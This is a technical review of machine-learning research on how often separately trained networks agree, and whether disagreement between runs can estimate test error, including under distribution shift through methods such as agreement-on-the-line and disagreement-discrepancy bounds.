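More recently, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) measured agreement between seeds in a language model. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, they fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a model from 2019, on 13 standard tasks with five seeds each. The table gives their results for six two-class tasks. The last two columns are calculated from their figures using the bias-variance decomposition.

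| Task | Agreement | Accuracy | Variance | Squared bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 98.1% | 95.7% | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 96.8% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 94.8% | 85.1% | 2.6% | 12.3% |
| WiC (does a word mean the same in two sentences?) | 79.1% | 68.4% | 10.5% | 21.1% |
| MultiRC (is an answer about a passage correct?) | 76.2% | 79.0% | 11.9% | 9.1% |
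| COPA (which cause or effect is more plausible?) | 67.6% | 73.2% | 16.2% | 10.6% |

Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy in the lower half of the table. The models agree more on WiC than on MultiRC, but are about ten percentage points less accurate on WiC. Failed training runs may be part of the reason. The standard deviation of accuracy between seeds was 12 points on MultiRC and less than 3 on WiC. Four runs at 85% and one near 55% would produce the MultiRC figures. In that case the low agreement would mostly reflect one bad run, and an estimate from only two seeds could be much too high or much too low.

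These tasks also differ in their texts and training-set sizes, so they don't isolate the effect of the labels as the CIFAR-10 experiment does. Zhou and colleagues found a correlation of 0.41 between agreement and training-set size (on a log scale), which is modest for 13 tasks.

Models trained from scratch agree less. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compared ten training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The runs differed in their initial weights and in how the training text was divided into batches. On multiple-choice questions, agreement between runs peaked at a kappa of about 0.7 around step 1,000 of 143,000, then fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. If answers are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option 62.5% of the time.

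The peak came before most of the improvement in accuracy. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found a similar pattern in the same family of models by comparing the probabilities they assign to the next token (a word or part of a word). Up to about step 256, the models become more alike as they learn how common each token is, while mostly ignoring the context. Once they start using context, they move apart sharply, even as their predictions keep improving. From about step 2,000 they slowly converge again. The larger models converge faster, and the smallest finish about as far apart as they started. Early agreement, like the raised agreement on coin flips with little training data, can therefore occur when models have learned very little.

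Seeds also affect how models distribute attention. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares the amount of attention that models give to each token in a document. Models of the same size trained from different seeds had an average similarity of 0.82, against 0.97 for a model and its instruction-trained version. The comparison is rough because the pairs with different seeds were compared on longer texts. Models with similar attention may also make different predictions.

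All of these models are small by current standards. Van der Wal and colleagues mention that another group trained ten 7-billion-parameter models from different seeds in 2024 but had not released them.

Relabelling the next word of a text changes the text itself, but researchers can still compare agreement across kinds of words. Fehlauer and colleagues found that, by the end of training, language models trained from different seeds agreed closely on frequent tokens and on function words such as determiners and prepositions. The models agreed less on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they agreed less at the end of training than before it began.

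## How closely disagreement matches test error on inputs of the same kind

If two networks each have a test error of ε, their disagreement rate can be anything from 0, when they make identical mistakes, to 2ε, when they never err on the same input. On standard image datasets, it is usually close to ε. When it is, the disagreement between two training runs can be used to estimate test error without test labels.

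### Separate training sets

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) compared a classifier's test accuracy with the share of test inputs on which it agreed with a second classifier of the same kind. They trained the two on non-overlapping training sets of equal size until each fitted its training labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), accuracy and agreement were close at every training-set size they tried, up to 25,000 images.

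The match also held for classifiers other than neural networks. Kernel classifiers, which label an input by its weighted similarity to the training examples, showed it on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). Single decision trees showed it on 92 mostly small datasets from the UCI repository. Some of the kernel results deviated a little, but even classifiers with high error roughly followed the pattern.

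When two classifiers each get half the answers right on a ten-class problem, their observed agreement is about 50%. If every input were equally hard and their errors were independent and evenly spread over the nine wrong classes, both would be right on 25% of the inputs and they would give the same wrong answer on about 3%, for an agreement of about 28%. If they made exactly the same mistakes, they would agree on every input.

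Nakkiran and Bansal tested a simple explanation for this match, and their results did not fit it. The explanation is that every test input is either easy, so that all classifiers get it right, or hard, so that each picks a class at random. Disagreement would then equal test error, because on a hard input a classifier matches another classifier's random pick exactly as often as it matches the label. If this were so, either 100% or about 10% of the networks should be right about any given CIFAR-10 image. Among 100 ResNet-18s, each trained on a random 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, the shares did not cluster at those two values.

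The match also fails for individual images, where disagreement is a poor estimate of error. Nakkiran and Bansal calculated the difference between accuracy and agreement for each test image, using 5,000 pairs of runs of a kernel classifier trained on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. The differences averaged 0.008, but their absolute values averaged 0.133. The classifiers agree more often than they are right on some images and less often on others, so the differences nearly cancel when averaged.

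Nakkiran and Bansal prove a bound on the gap between accuracy and agreement for one method, the nearest-neighbour rule. The rule gives a test input x the label of the most similar training example, x₁, so its accuracy is the probability that x and x₁ have the same label. A second copy, with a separate training set, uses the label of its own most similar example, x₂, so agreement is the probability that x₁ and x₂ have the same label. Suppose the label of each input is independent of the others once the inputs are fixed. Then the probability that two labels match depends only on the two inputs, so accuracy equals agreement if the pairs (x, x₁) and (x₁, x₂) have the same distribution. If the two distributions differ by at most δ in total variation (the largest difference in the probability of any event), accuracy and agreement differ by at most δ.

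The proof depends mostly on that assumption. Two images that both resemble a third may resemble each other less than they resemble it, in which case agreement could fall below accuracy. The proof also requires separate training sets, because two copies of the rule with the same training set never disagree.

### One training set and a new seed

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) found that neural networks trained on the same data disagreed only slightly less than networks trained on different data. They trained pairs of ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a 2,000-image subset of CIFAR-10. They varied the network width, learning rate, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), batch size and whether training used data augmentation (random alterations of the training images).

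When the two networks trained on separate halves of the data, test error was typically 0.9 to 1.0 times the disagreement rate. When they trained on the same data and differed only in initial weights or the order of examples, it was typically 1.0 to 1.3 times. On CIFAR-100 and the 2,000-image subset, where errors reached 50% to 60%, the ranges were wider, at 0.9 to 1.1 and 0.7 to 1.3.

Jiang and colleagues named this pattern the generalisation disagreement equality (GDE). A learning algorithm satisfies the GDE on a source of test inputs if its expected test error equals the expected disagreement rate between two runs. The table gives their averages over 100 networks trained on 10,000 images.

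| What differs between runs | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 67.9% | 69.5% |
| Training images only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 68.2% | 69.8% |
| Initial weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 68.1% | 59.5% |
| Data order only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 67.9% | 58.8% |

When the networks share a training set, disagreement underestimates test error by about three percentage points on CIFAR-10 and nine on CIFAR-100. One would expect an underestimate, since the networks also share any mistakes the training set causes.

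Training settings with higher disagreement also tend to have higher test error. The next table gives two measures of this relationship for CIFAR-10. R² is 1 if the points on a plot of error against disagreement lie exactly on a straight line, and Kendall's tau is 1 if disagreement and error rank all the settings in the same order.

| What differs between runs | R², all settings | R², without / with augmentation | Tau, all settings | Tau, without / with augmentation |
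|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images and initial weights | 0.986 | 0.888 / 0.984 | 0.899 | 0.752 / 0.829 |
| Training images only | 0.998 | 0.977 / 0.963 | 0.948 | 0.891 / 0.891 |
| Initial weights only | 0.983 | 0.923 / 0.881 | 0.858 | 0.771 / 0.650 |
| Data order only | 0.941 | 0.728 / 0.737 | 0.807 | 0.582 / 0.626 |

The correlations are mostly weaker within each group than overall, so part of the overall correlation comes from the difference between networks trained with and without augmentation. When only the data order changes, tau is 0.807, which means that ranking settings by disagreement puts about 90% of pairs in the right order. Within the groups, this falls to about 80%. Disagreement is better for detecting large differences in error than for ranking similar networks.

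A single pair of runs gives a usable but rough estimate of test error. For ResNet-18s trained without data augmentation from different initial weights, the test error and disagreement of one pair differed by 11.2% of their mean. Averaging over four pairs reduced this to 3.4%.

The uncertainty can be larger than the sampling error expected from the number of test images. Among the CIFAR-10 networks in the first table that differed in initial weights, disagreement varied by about 2.2 percentage points between pairs. If matches on different images were independent, 10,000 test images would give a spread of only 0.46 points. These runs evidently differed in overall quality, unlike the fully trained networks in Jordan's experiment.

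The image datasets also included an exception. For fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, disagreement matched test error less closely, but the two were equal when the training set was only 2,000 digits.

### Equal bias and variance

Since the disagreement rate is twice the variance, the GDE holds exactly when the average squared bias equals the average variance. More generally,

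test error / disagreement rate = ½ × (1 + squared bias / variance)

When test error is 1.3 times the disagreement rate, the upper end of what Jiang and colleagues found, squared bias is 1.6 times the variance. For the CIFAR-100 networks that differed only in initial weights, the variance was 29.7 percentage points and the squared bias was 38.4. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) also derives the GDE from a relation between bias and variance. Its definitions make both terms twice as large as they are here, so in that paper the disagreement rate equals the variance.

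The same condition also describes how often the networks share mistakes. Two networks, A and B, agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. A is right when both are right or when only A is. Agreement therefore equals A's accuracy if, on the inputs that B gets wrong, A repeats B's answer as often as it gives the correct one.

With two classes, if networks A and B disagree at the same rate as each makes errors, A is wrong on half of the inputs that B gets wrong. This also follows from a lemma in the textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025). The lemma is that the probability of both networks being wrong equals their average error minus half their disagreement rate. When disagreement equals error, that probability is half the error.

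No law of statistics requires networks to repeat exactly half of each other's mistakes.

### Calibration implies the equality

Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that the runs, taken together, are calibrated. For each test input, let q_k be the share of runs that predict class k. The runs are calibrated if these shares match the frequencies of the labels. For example, among all inputs for which 90% of runs predict "cat", 90% should be cats. In symbols, for every class k and every share q,

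P(label is k | q_k = q) = q

They prove that if this holds for the test inputs, so does the GDE. Suppose there are 100 images with two possible classes, and 90% of runs predict class 0 for each image. Two runs disagree on any given image with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. By calibration, 90 of the images belong to class 0, and a run gets each of them wrong with probability 0.1, which makes nine expected errors. The other ten belong to class 1, and a run gets each wrong with probability 0.9, which adds another nine. The expected error is therefore also 18%.

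The same calculation works for any share q and gives 2q(1 − q) for both quantities. Every test image belongs to a group of images that share a value of q, so the equality holds for the whole test set. It doesn't hold for single images. In the example, disagreement is 18% on every image, but the error is 10% on 90 images and 90% on the other ten. These differences cancel out over the 100 images, and Nakkiran and Bansal observed this kind of cancellation.

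The theorem applies to any learning algorithm, any source of randomness and any test inputs on which the runs are calibrated.

With more than two classes, a weaker condition is enough. Class-aggregated calibration pools the classes instead of requiring each one to be calibrated separately. Let N(q) be the average number of classes per input that a share q of the runs predict, and let C(q) be the probability that the correct class is one of them. The condition is that C(q) = q × N(q) for every q. The class-aggregated calibration error (CACE) adds up the deviations:

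CACE = Σ_q |C(q) − q × N(q)|

Jiang and colleagues prove that expected test error and expected disagreement differ by at most the class-aggregated calibration error (CACE). With 100 CIFAR-10 networks, they estimated the CACE at 0.04 to 0.05 when the training images differed and at about 0.10 when only the initial weights or data order differed. The actual differences between test error and disagreement were about 0.01 and 0.03, respectively. On CIFAR-100, the CACE was about 0.13 with different training images and 0.38 to 0.39 with a shared training set. The bound is loose, at three to nine times the actual difference, but calibration is worse in the same cases where disagreement estimates error less accurately.

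Calibration is sufficient for the GDE but not necessary. Suppose that, in a two-class problem, 10% of runs predict class 0 on each input in one half of the data and 20% do so on each input in the other half. The disagreement rates are 0.18 and 0.32, which average 0.25. If class 0 is the true label for 25% of the first half and none of the second, the runs are not calibrated, but their error rates are 0.30 and 0.20, which also average 0.25.

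Why training produces calibrated runs is an open question. Jiang and colleagues consider the idea that two runs with different data orders train on mostly different images in their first few steps, and so start out as if they had separate training sets. This can't be the whole explanation, because runs with the same data order but different initial weights behave in much the same way.

### The circularity objection

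Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the calibration condition almost restates the conclusion. In the notation above, their argument takes a few lines. If a share q of the runs predict the correct class, the expected accuracy on that input is q, so

expected accuracy = Σ_q q × C(q)

The probability that two runs agree on an input is the sum of the squared shares, so

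agreement score = Σ_q q × [q × N(q)]

Under class-aggregated calibration, C(q) equals q × N(q) for every q, so the two sums match term by term. The bound also follows, because each q is at most 1.

This argument works for any classifier that outputs probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues also note, and does not require separate training runs. The disagreement rate is then the error one would expect if the probabilities were correct. Kirsch and Gal show how this can differ from the actual error, using a model that gives class A a probability of 0.2 when its true frequency is 0.7. If the model samples its answers from its own probabilities, its accuracy is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38, but two such answers agree with probability 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68.

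Their practical objection is more serious. Measuring calibration on the test inputs requires test labels, and anyone who has those can calculate the test error directly. Without them, one has to assume that calibration measured on other labelled data also holds on the test inputs.

Kirsch and Gal tested that assumption by training 25 wide 28-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs each. They started with the test images on which the networks disagreed least, then gradually added images with more disagreement. All three calibration errors they measured, including the CACE, increased as they added these images. They found the same with models trained on ImageNet. The bound is therefore weakest on the inputs where error is likely to be high, which is where an estimate is most useful.

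The same experiment also supports the GDE. Test error rose almost linearly with disagreement, and the difference between the two levelled off even though calibration kept getting worse. Kirsch and Gal accept that the regularity exists but conclude that these calibration measures don't explain it.

The objection to the proof seems right, but the theorem is still useful because it connects the GDE to a separate finding from earlier studies, that ensembles of networks tend to be well calibrated. The connection is imperfect because those studies typically averaged the networks' probabilities, whereas the theorem applies to counts of their final answers. In Kirsch and Gal's experiment, averaging probabilities gave better calibration than counting answers.

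After reading a draft of the critique, Jiang and colleagues added a caveat to the final version of their paper. They acknowledge that they cannot say when to expect calibration, and that having to check it with labelled test data "would defeat the purpose" of the method. They still think it may be safe to assume calibration when the test inputs come from the same source as the training data.

*Bound to Disagree* (2026) gives a guarantee that doesn't rely on calibration. It uses disagreement on unlabelled inputs to bound the difference between two models' losses, so if one model's loss already has a proven bound, the other's can be bounded too.

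### Noisy labels

Another of Nakkiran and Bansal's experiments suggests why runs might be calibrated when labels are noisy. They labelled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, but mislabelled 30% of the cats in the training set as objects. A wide ResNet that fitted all these labels classified about 30% of the cats in the test set as objects, and got most other animals right. This is closer to drawing each cat's label at random with the training frequencies than to minimising error, which would mean calling every cat an animal.

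Suppose 30% of the cats in a training set have the same wrong label, and two networks trained on it each give any cat that wrong label with a 30% chance, independently of each other. They agree on 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the cats and disagree on 42%. If the test labels are as noisy as the training labels, each network also matches the label on 58% of the cats, so its test error is 42% too. Against correct test labels, its error is only 30%. In this example, disagreement estimates the error on labels with the same noise as the training set and overestimates the error on correct ones.

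Two networks trained on the same data share its mislabelled examples, so they may not behave independently. Nakkiran and Bansal observed that for some neural networks, changing only the initial weights had much the same effect as changing the training data. But the wide networks that Somepalli and colleagues trained with 20% wrong labels agreed closely with each other. How well the GDE holds for a noisy training set probably depends on the network's width as well as the noise.

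Disagreement no longer equals test error when networks are combined into ensembles that decide by majority vote. In the cat example, large ensembles of independent networks would classify nearly every cat as an animal, so two ensembles would almost never disagree, but each would still have 30% error against the noisy labels. Nakkiran and Bansal expect ensembles to violate their conjectures for this reason.

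### How far the regularity extends

The GDE is consistent with the earlier result that agreement alone guarantees no minimum accuracy, because the lowest accuracies occur only when the test labels are reversed. The GDE has been observed with ordinary labels and random splits, where the test labels follow the same pattern as the training labels and so are not reversed.

Even on inputs of the same kind as the training data, disagreement can differ from test error. In the experiments of Atanov and colleagues, networks trained on the green-pixel labelling had 4% error but 2% disagreement. When labels are assigned by coin flip, both figures are close to 50%, so the two can match even when the networks have learned nothing that generalises.

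Fine-tuned language models can deviate further. Zhou and colleagues did not test the GDE, but their results for RoBERTa-large allow a comparison.

| Task | Test error | Disagreement | Error / disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 4.3% | 1.9% | 2.3 |
| QNLI | 5.5% | 3.2% | 1.7 |
| BoolQ | 14.9% | 5.2% | 2.9 |
| WiC | 31.6% | 20.9% | 1.5 |
| MultiRC | 21.0% | 23.8% | 0.9 |
| COPA | 26.8% | 32.4% | 0.8 |

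Disagreement would be a poor estimate of error here, especially on BoolQ, where it would underestimate the error by almost two thirds. One possible reason is that all the runs start from the same pre-trained model and inherit its mistakes. But pre-training doesn't always have this effect, since disagreement was close to test error for the pre-trained image networks that Jiang and colleagues tested on images from their training source.

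Language models trained from scratch offer only indirect evidence. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares models from three seeds on pairs of sentences, checking whether each model gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. The few grammatical phenomena on which the seeds differed most also tended to have low accuracy, including one with a mean accuracy of 75.2%. This is consistent with a link between disagreement and error, but the paper compares only the seeds' accuracy scores, so two models that were equally accurate but made different mistakes would count as fully agreeing.

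The link between disagreement and test error can also reverse partway through training. Fehlauer and colleagues found that language models' predictions became less alike while the models were still improving, although they compared predicted probabilities instead of final answers.

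## Agreement on test inputs from a different source

Networks often have to classify inputs that differ in kind from their training examples, such as tissue slides from a new hospital. Comparing two networks' answers on such inputs is just as easy, since it takes no labels. But most of the evidence that disagreement is close to test error (the GDE) comes from inputs of the same kind as the training data.

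### Images with no correct answer

Atanov and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their agreement on eight other image collections: CIFAR-100, textures, satellite images, street scenes, flowers, pets, house numbers, and CLEVR (computer-generated scenes of simple objects). They also used images of random noise. On all of these, networks trained on class groupings still agreed more than networks trained on labels set by coin flips.

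CLEVR scenes and noise images contain no animals or vehicles, so "animal or vehicle?" has no correct answer for them, and agreement on these images can't measure accuracy. The networks still gave fairly consistent answers.

Agreement on the class groupings varied considerably between collections. For ResNet-18 and the MLP, agreement stayed almost constant across collections on discovered tasks, which are labellings found by an automatic search for high agreement. Atanov and colleagues suggest that these labellings depend on patterns less specific to one kind of image. Some seem to follow colour, for example, and a network can apply a colour rule to a flower or a texture as easily as to a CIFAR-10 photograph.

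### Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues tested the GDE on PACS, a dataset of photos, art, cartoons and sketches from the same seven classes. They trained pairs of 50-layer ResNets on one style and measured test error and disagreement on all four. Some pairs started from random weights and others from weights pre-trained on ImageNet.

For the pre-trained networks, disagreement was close to test error in nine of the twelve combinations where the training and test styles differed. The exceptions were training on photos and testing on cartoons, training on photos and testing on sketches, and training on sketches and testing on photos. Direction mattered for photos and cartoons, since disagreement was close to test error when networks trained on cartoons were tested on photos. Someone with only unlabelled sketches would have had no obvious way to tell whether disagreement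 was close to test error.

Pre-training often brought disagreement and error closer together. Jiang and colleagues found this counterintuitive, since shared features should make disagreement rarer.

### Agreement-on-the-line

*Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to use agreement that doesn't require it to equal accuracy. It builds on a finding by Miller and colleagues that plotting many models' accuracy on the source (inputs like the training data) against their accuracy on the target (the new kind of input) often gives points close to a straight line.

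The plot uses a probit scale, which replaces each share p with Φ⁻¹(p), the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For example, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1.

Drawing the accuracy line requires target labels. But Baek and colleagues plotted pairs of neural networks by their agreement on the source and on the target, and found that the points often lay on nearly the same line as the accuracies. The table gives the slope and intercept of both lines for six of their shifts. CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are newer collections made to resemble CIFAR-10.

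| Target | Slope, accuracy / agreement | Intercept, accuracy / agreement | R², accuracy / agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.842 / 0.857 | −0.216 / −0.205 | 0.999 / 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 0.768 / 0.839 | −0.287 / −0.226 | 0.999 / 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 with added fog | 0.834 / 0.870 | −0.228 / −0.239 | 0.995 / 0.996 |
| fMoW (satellite images) | 0.952 / 0.954 | −0.163 / −0.121 | 0.998 / 0.995 |
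| Camelyon17 (tissue from other hospitals) | 0.373 / 0.381 | 0.046 / 0.075 | 0.263 / 0.226 |
| iWildCam (wildlife cameras) | 0.700 / 0.411 | −0.037 / −0.094 | 0.738 / 0.424 |

On Camelyon17 and iWildCam, neither accuracy nor agreement follows a line closely.

The GDE doesn't explain these results, because the agreement and accuracy lines match even when agreement differs from accuracy. This happens both for pairs of networks with different architectures and for checkpoints saved during a single training run. The match seems to be specific to neural networks. Random forests, nearest-neighbour classifiers and several other methods fell on the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement lines had a different slope and intercept.

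### Estimating accuracy from the line

Baek and colleagues' simpler estimator, ALine-S, takes a set of networks, labelled source images and unlabelled target images.

1. Measure each network's accuracy on the source images.
2. Count how often each pair of networks agrees on the source images, and how often on the target images.
3. Convert the agreement figures to probits and fit a straight line, which gives a slope a and an intercept b.
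4. Estimate each network's target accuracy from Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b.

For a network with 95% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 88.3% accuracy on the fog images: the probit of 0.95 is 1.645, and 0.870 × 1.645 − 0.239 = 1.19, which is the probit of 88.3%. The accuracy line, which a user would not have in practice, gives 87.4%.

A second estimator, ALine-D, also uses the target agreement of the particular networks in question. If both lines have the same slope and intercept, subtracting one equation from the other removes b, and for any two networks

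mean Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(target agreement) + a × [mean Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) − Φ⁻¹(source agreement)]

The bracketed term corrects for the difference between agreement and accuracy on the source. If the two are equal, the correction is zero and the estimate equals the target agreement, as under the GDE. If two networks are each 90% accurate on the source but agree on 94% of it, and they agree on 85% of the target, then with a slope of 0.87 the estimate is 1.036 + 0.87 × (1.282 − 1.555) = 0.80 on the probit scale. This is an accuracy of about 79%, compared with 85% without the correction.

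Each pair of networks gives one equation with two unknown target accuracies. Three networks give three equations, enough to solve for all three accuracies. With more networks, ALine-D fits the accuracies by least squares.

Baek and colleagues compared both estimators with uncorrected agreement and with methods that use a network's confidence, the probability it gives its chosen class. Average confidence estimates accuracy as the mean of these probabilities. Average thresholded confidence (ATC) sets a threshold so that the share of source inputs with confidence above it equals the source accuracy, then estimates target accuracy as the share of target inputs above the same threshold. The table shows each method's mean absolute error in percentage points.

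| Target | ALine-D | ALine-S | ATC | Average confidence | Uncorrected agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.11 | 1.17 | 1.21 | 4.51 | 5.98 |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 3.93 | 3.93 | 4.35 | 8.23 | 5.42 |
| ImageNetV2 | 2.06 | 2.08 | 1.14 | 66.2 | 6.70 |
| CIFAR-10 with fog | 1.45 | 1.75 | 1.78 | 4.47 | 3.47 |
| fMoW | 1.30 | 1.44 | 1.53 | 2.89 | 8.99 |
| RxRx1 (cell microscopy) | 0.27 | 0.52 | 2.97 | 2.46 | 8.69 |
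| Camelyon17 | 5.47 | 8.31 | 11.93 | 13.30 | 6.79 |
| iWildCam | 4.95 | 6.01 | 12.12 | 4.46 | 7.35 |

The correction greatly reduces the error, for example from 9 points to 1.3 on fMoW. ATC is often nearly as good, although Baek and colleagues found it unreliable for networks with low target accuracy.

ALine's main advantage is that users can check its estimates without target labels. If the agreement points don't lie on a line, the estimate is suspect. This check would have flagged Camelyon17 and iWildCam, but not CIFAR-10.2, where the agreement points lie very close to a line whose slope differs significantly from that of the accuracy line. ALine's error on CIFAR-10.2 is more than three times its error on CIFAR-10.1.

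The method doesn't always require many training runs. With checkpoints from only one run, ALine-D had an average error of 2.19 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.61 on ImageNetV2.

### When theory predicts a line

Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, looked for the conditions under which these lines appear in a model simple enough to analyse exactly. The model is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random initial weights while the second is trained. The inputs follow a bell-curve distribution whose shape differs between source and target. The network predicts a number, so disagreement is again an average squared difference.

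They proved that if the network has more hidden units than training examples, and training puts no penalty on large weights, target disagreement is an exact linear function of source disagreement as the width varies. Prediction error follows a line with the same slope but possibly a different intercept. For two networks with the same training set and different random weights, the disagreement line goes through the origin, but the error line may not. An error estimate that uses the intercept of the disagreement line can therefore be off by a constant amount.

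The relation is only approximately linear with a penalty on large weights. There is no linear relation if the network has fewer hidden units than training examples, or if the two networks share their random weights and differ only in their training data.

Lee and colleagues also trained these models on real images. Disagreement followed a line on corrupted CIFAR-10, corrupted Tiny ImageNet and Camelyon17, but error did not follow a clear line, especially on the last two. They attribute this to a change in how the labels relate to the images, which agreement can't reflect.

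This weakens Baek and colleagues' check. In their experiments with ordinary neural networks, agreement and accuracy either both followed a line or neither did, but in the random-feature models, agreement can follow a line when accuracy doesn't.

### Fine-tuned models

Networks fine-tuned from the same pre-trained model may be too similar for the method to work. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (Saxena et al., 2024) tested this with CLIP, a model pre-trained on images and their captions, and with several language models. The runs differed in only one of three ways: the initial weights of the final layer (the "head"), the order of the training data, or the subset of that data used.

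Only random heads reliably made the agreement line match the accuracy line. With the other two, the networks agreed almost as often on the target as on the source, even though their accuracy fell. The table gives the error of ALine-D as a percentage of the true score.

| What differs between runs | CLIP, corrupted CIFAR-10 | Question answering, Amazon reviews | Question answering, Reddit | Sentence-pair classification (SNLI) |
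|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial head | 14.6% | 6.3% | 3.5% | 11.7% |
| Data order | 37.0% | 10.3% | 9.6% | 15.4% |
| Data subset | 35.9% | 16.2% | 13.9% | 15.5% |

The choice matters much less for networks trained from scratch. One plausible reason is that light fine-tuning barely changes the pre-trained features, so a new data order leads to nearly the same classifier. Saxena and colleagues offer no theory for the effect of random heads.

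Combining different pre-trained models also worked for language tasks. After fine-tuning, eleven OPT, GPT and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters fell on one accuracy line. The agreement between them followed nearly the same line.

Uncorrected agreement did badly on most shifts. For CLIP on fMoW, its average error was 141% of the true accuracy, compared with 14% for ALine-D and 7% for ALine-S. These comparisons leave out shifts where agreement did not closely follow a line. The method was also unreliable for pre-trained models used without fine-tuning, which is how people use many large language models.

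### Looking for the worst disagreement

All these estimates rely on disagreement that arises by chance. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) uses a second classifier, the critic, trained to disagree with the first as much as possible on the target while still agreeing with it on the source. The discrepancy between two classifiers is their disagreement rate on the target minus their disagreement rate on the source.

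A classifier's error is its disagreement with the true labelling, so its target error equals its source error plus its discrepancy with the true labelling. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labelling, then

target error ≤ source error + discrepancy with the critic

Suppose a classifier has 5% source error, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of the source and 20% of the target. The bound is 5% + (20% − 3%) = 22%, before any allowance for the limited number of examples. The title includes "almost" because nobody can verify the assumption about the true labelling without target labels, but the assumption is plausible because the true labelling was not chosen to make this particular classifier perform badly.

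Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, point out that the critic's two goals conflict where source and target inputs overlap. In their version, they estimate the overlap and assume that disagreement there is no higher on the target than on the source. In their experiments, this improved the estimates of target error while keeping the bounds reliable.

### Recent comparisons

Recent work on estimating accuracy without labels often uses scores that need only one model. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) compared 12 such scores in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*. They did not test agreement, and they note that many agreement-based methods require several models or changes to the architecture.

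The nuclear norm, which is the sum of the singular values of the table of output probabilities, was the best score on average. It is high when a model is confident about individual inputs and spreads its predictions over many classes. Its average R² with true accuracy was 0.984 across test sets made mostly by corrupting images. For ranking different models on one test set, its average rank correlation with accuracy was 0.883. It was less reliable when some classes were much more common than others. It also requires the output probabilities, while agreement requires only the final answers.

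In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested ten methods, including the nuclear norm and an agreement method based on agreement-on-the-line, with 1,444 models on 29 datasets. Most methods worked well on artificial corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts, such as a change of camera location or background. Most earlier studies had tested such methods mainly on corruptions, so their results may be too optimistic about natural shifts.

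Choosing a model without labels also proved difficult on medical images. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (Sharma and Tapadiva, 2026) compares 15 pre-trained image models on white blood cells photographed with different equipment. All the models were nearly perfect on the source images, and their ranking there correlated at only 0.27 with their ranking on the most different target. The paper then tests whether the entropy of the average prediction can pick out a good model without target labels, and compares it with agreement-on-the-line.

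The entropy score looked excellent on samples with equal numbers of each cell type. But neutrophils dominate in real blood, and on skewed samples the models chosen by entropy scored 0.25 to 0.37 below the best available, on a scale from 0 to 1. Sharma and Tapadiva found no reliable way to choose a model without labels. Skewed samples are a problem for agreement too, because models that label almost every cell a neutrophil will agree by chance.

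## Cases in which networks agree on the wrong answer

Separate training runs can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may all pick up a pattern other than the intended one. Atanov and colleagues produced this failure on purpose by choosing which images of a dataset to train on and which to test on. It also happens unintentionally; for example, language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer to a question.

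### Building an adversarial split

An adversarial split needs two labellings of the same images. The target is the one the network is supposed to learn. The rival is a different one with a high agreement score, such as a discovered task (one found by automatic search). The training set contains the images where the two labels match, and the test set contains the images where they are opposite. The target supplies the labels in both sets.

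In this example with eight images, the target is "vehicle" and the rival is "mostly blue".

| Image | Vehicle? (target) | Mostly blue? (rival) | Part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane in the sky | 1 | 1 | training |
| Ship at sea | 1 | 1 | training |
| Deer in a field | 0 | 0 | training |
| Frog on a leaf | 0 | 0 | training |
| Truck on a dirt road | 1 | 0 | test |
| Car in a desert | 1 | 0 | test |
| Bird in the sky | 0 | 1 | test |
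| Cat on a blue blanket | 0 | 1 | test |

A network can fit the four training images perfectly by recognising vehicles or by detecting blue. Recognising vehicles gets all four test images right, but detecting blue gets them all wrong. If every network learns to detect blue, the agreement score is 1 and the accuracy is 0.

The training labels would be the same if "mostly blue" were the target, so the training set doesn't indicate which rule is intended. With two classes, each test prediction matches exactly one of the two labellings, so accuracy on the target and accuracy on the rival sum to 1. These accuracies therefore show which of two equally well-supported patterns the network follows more often.

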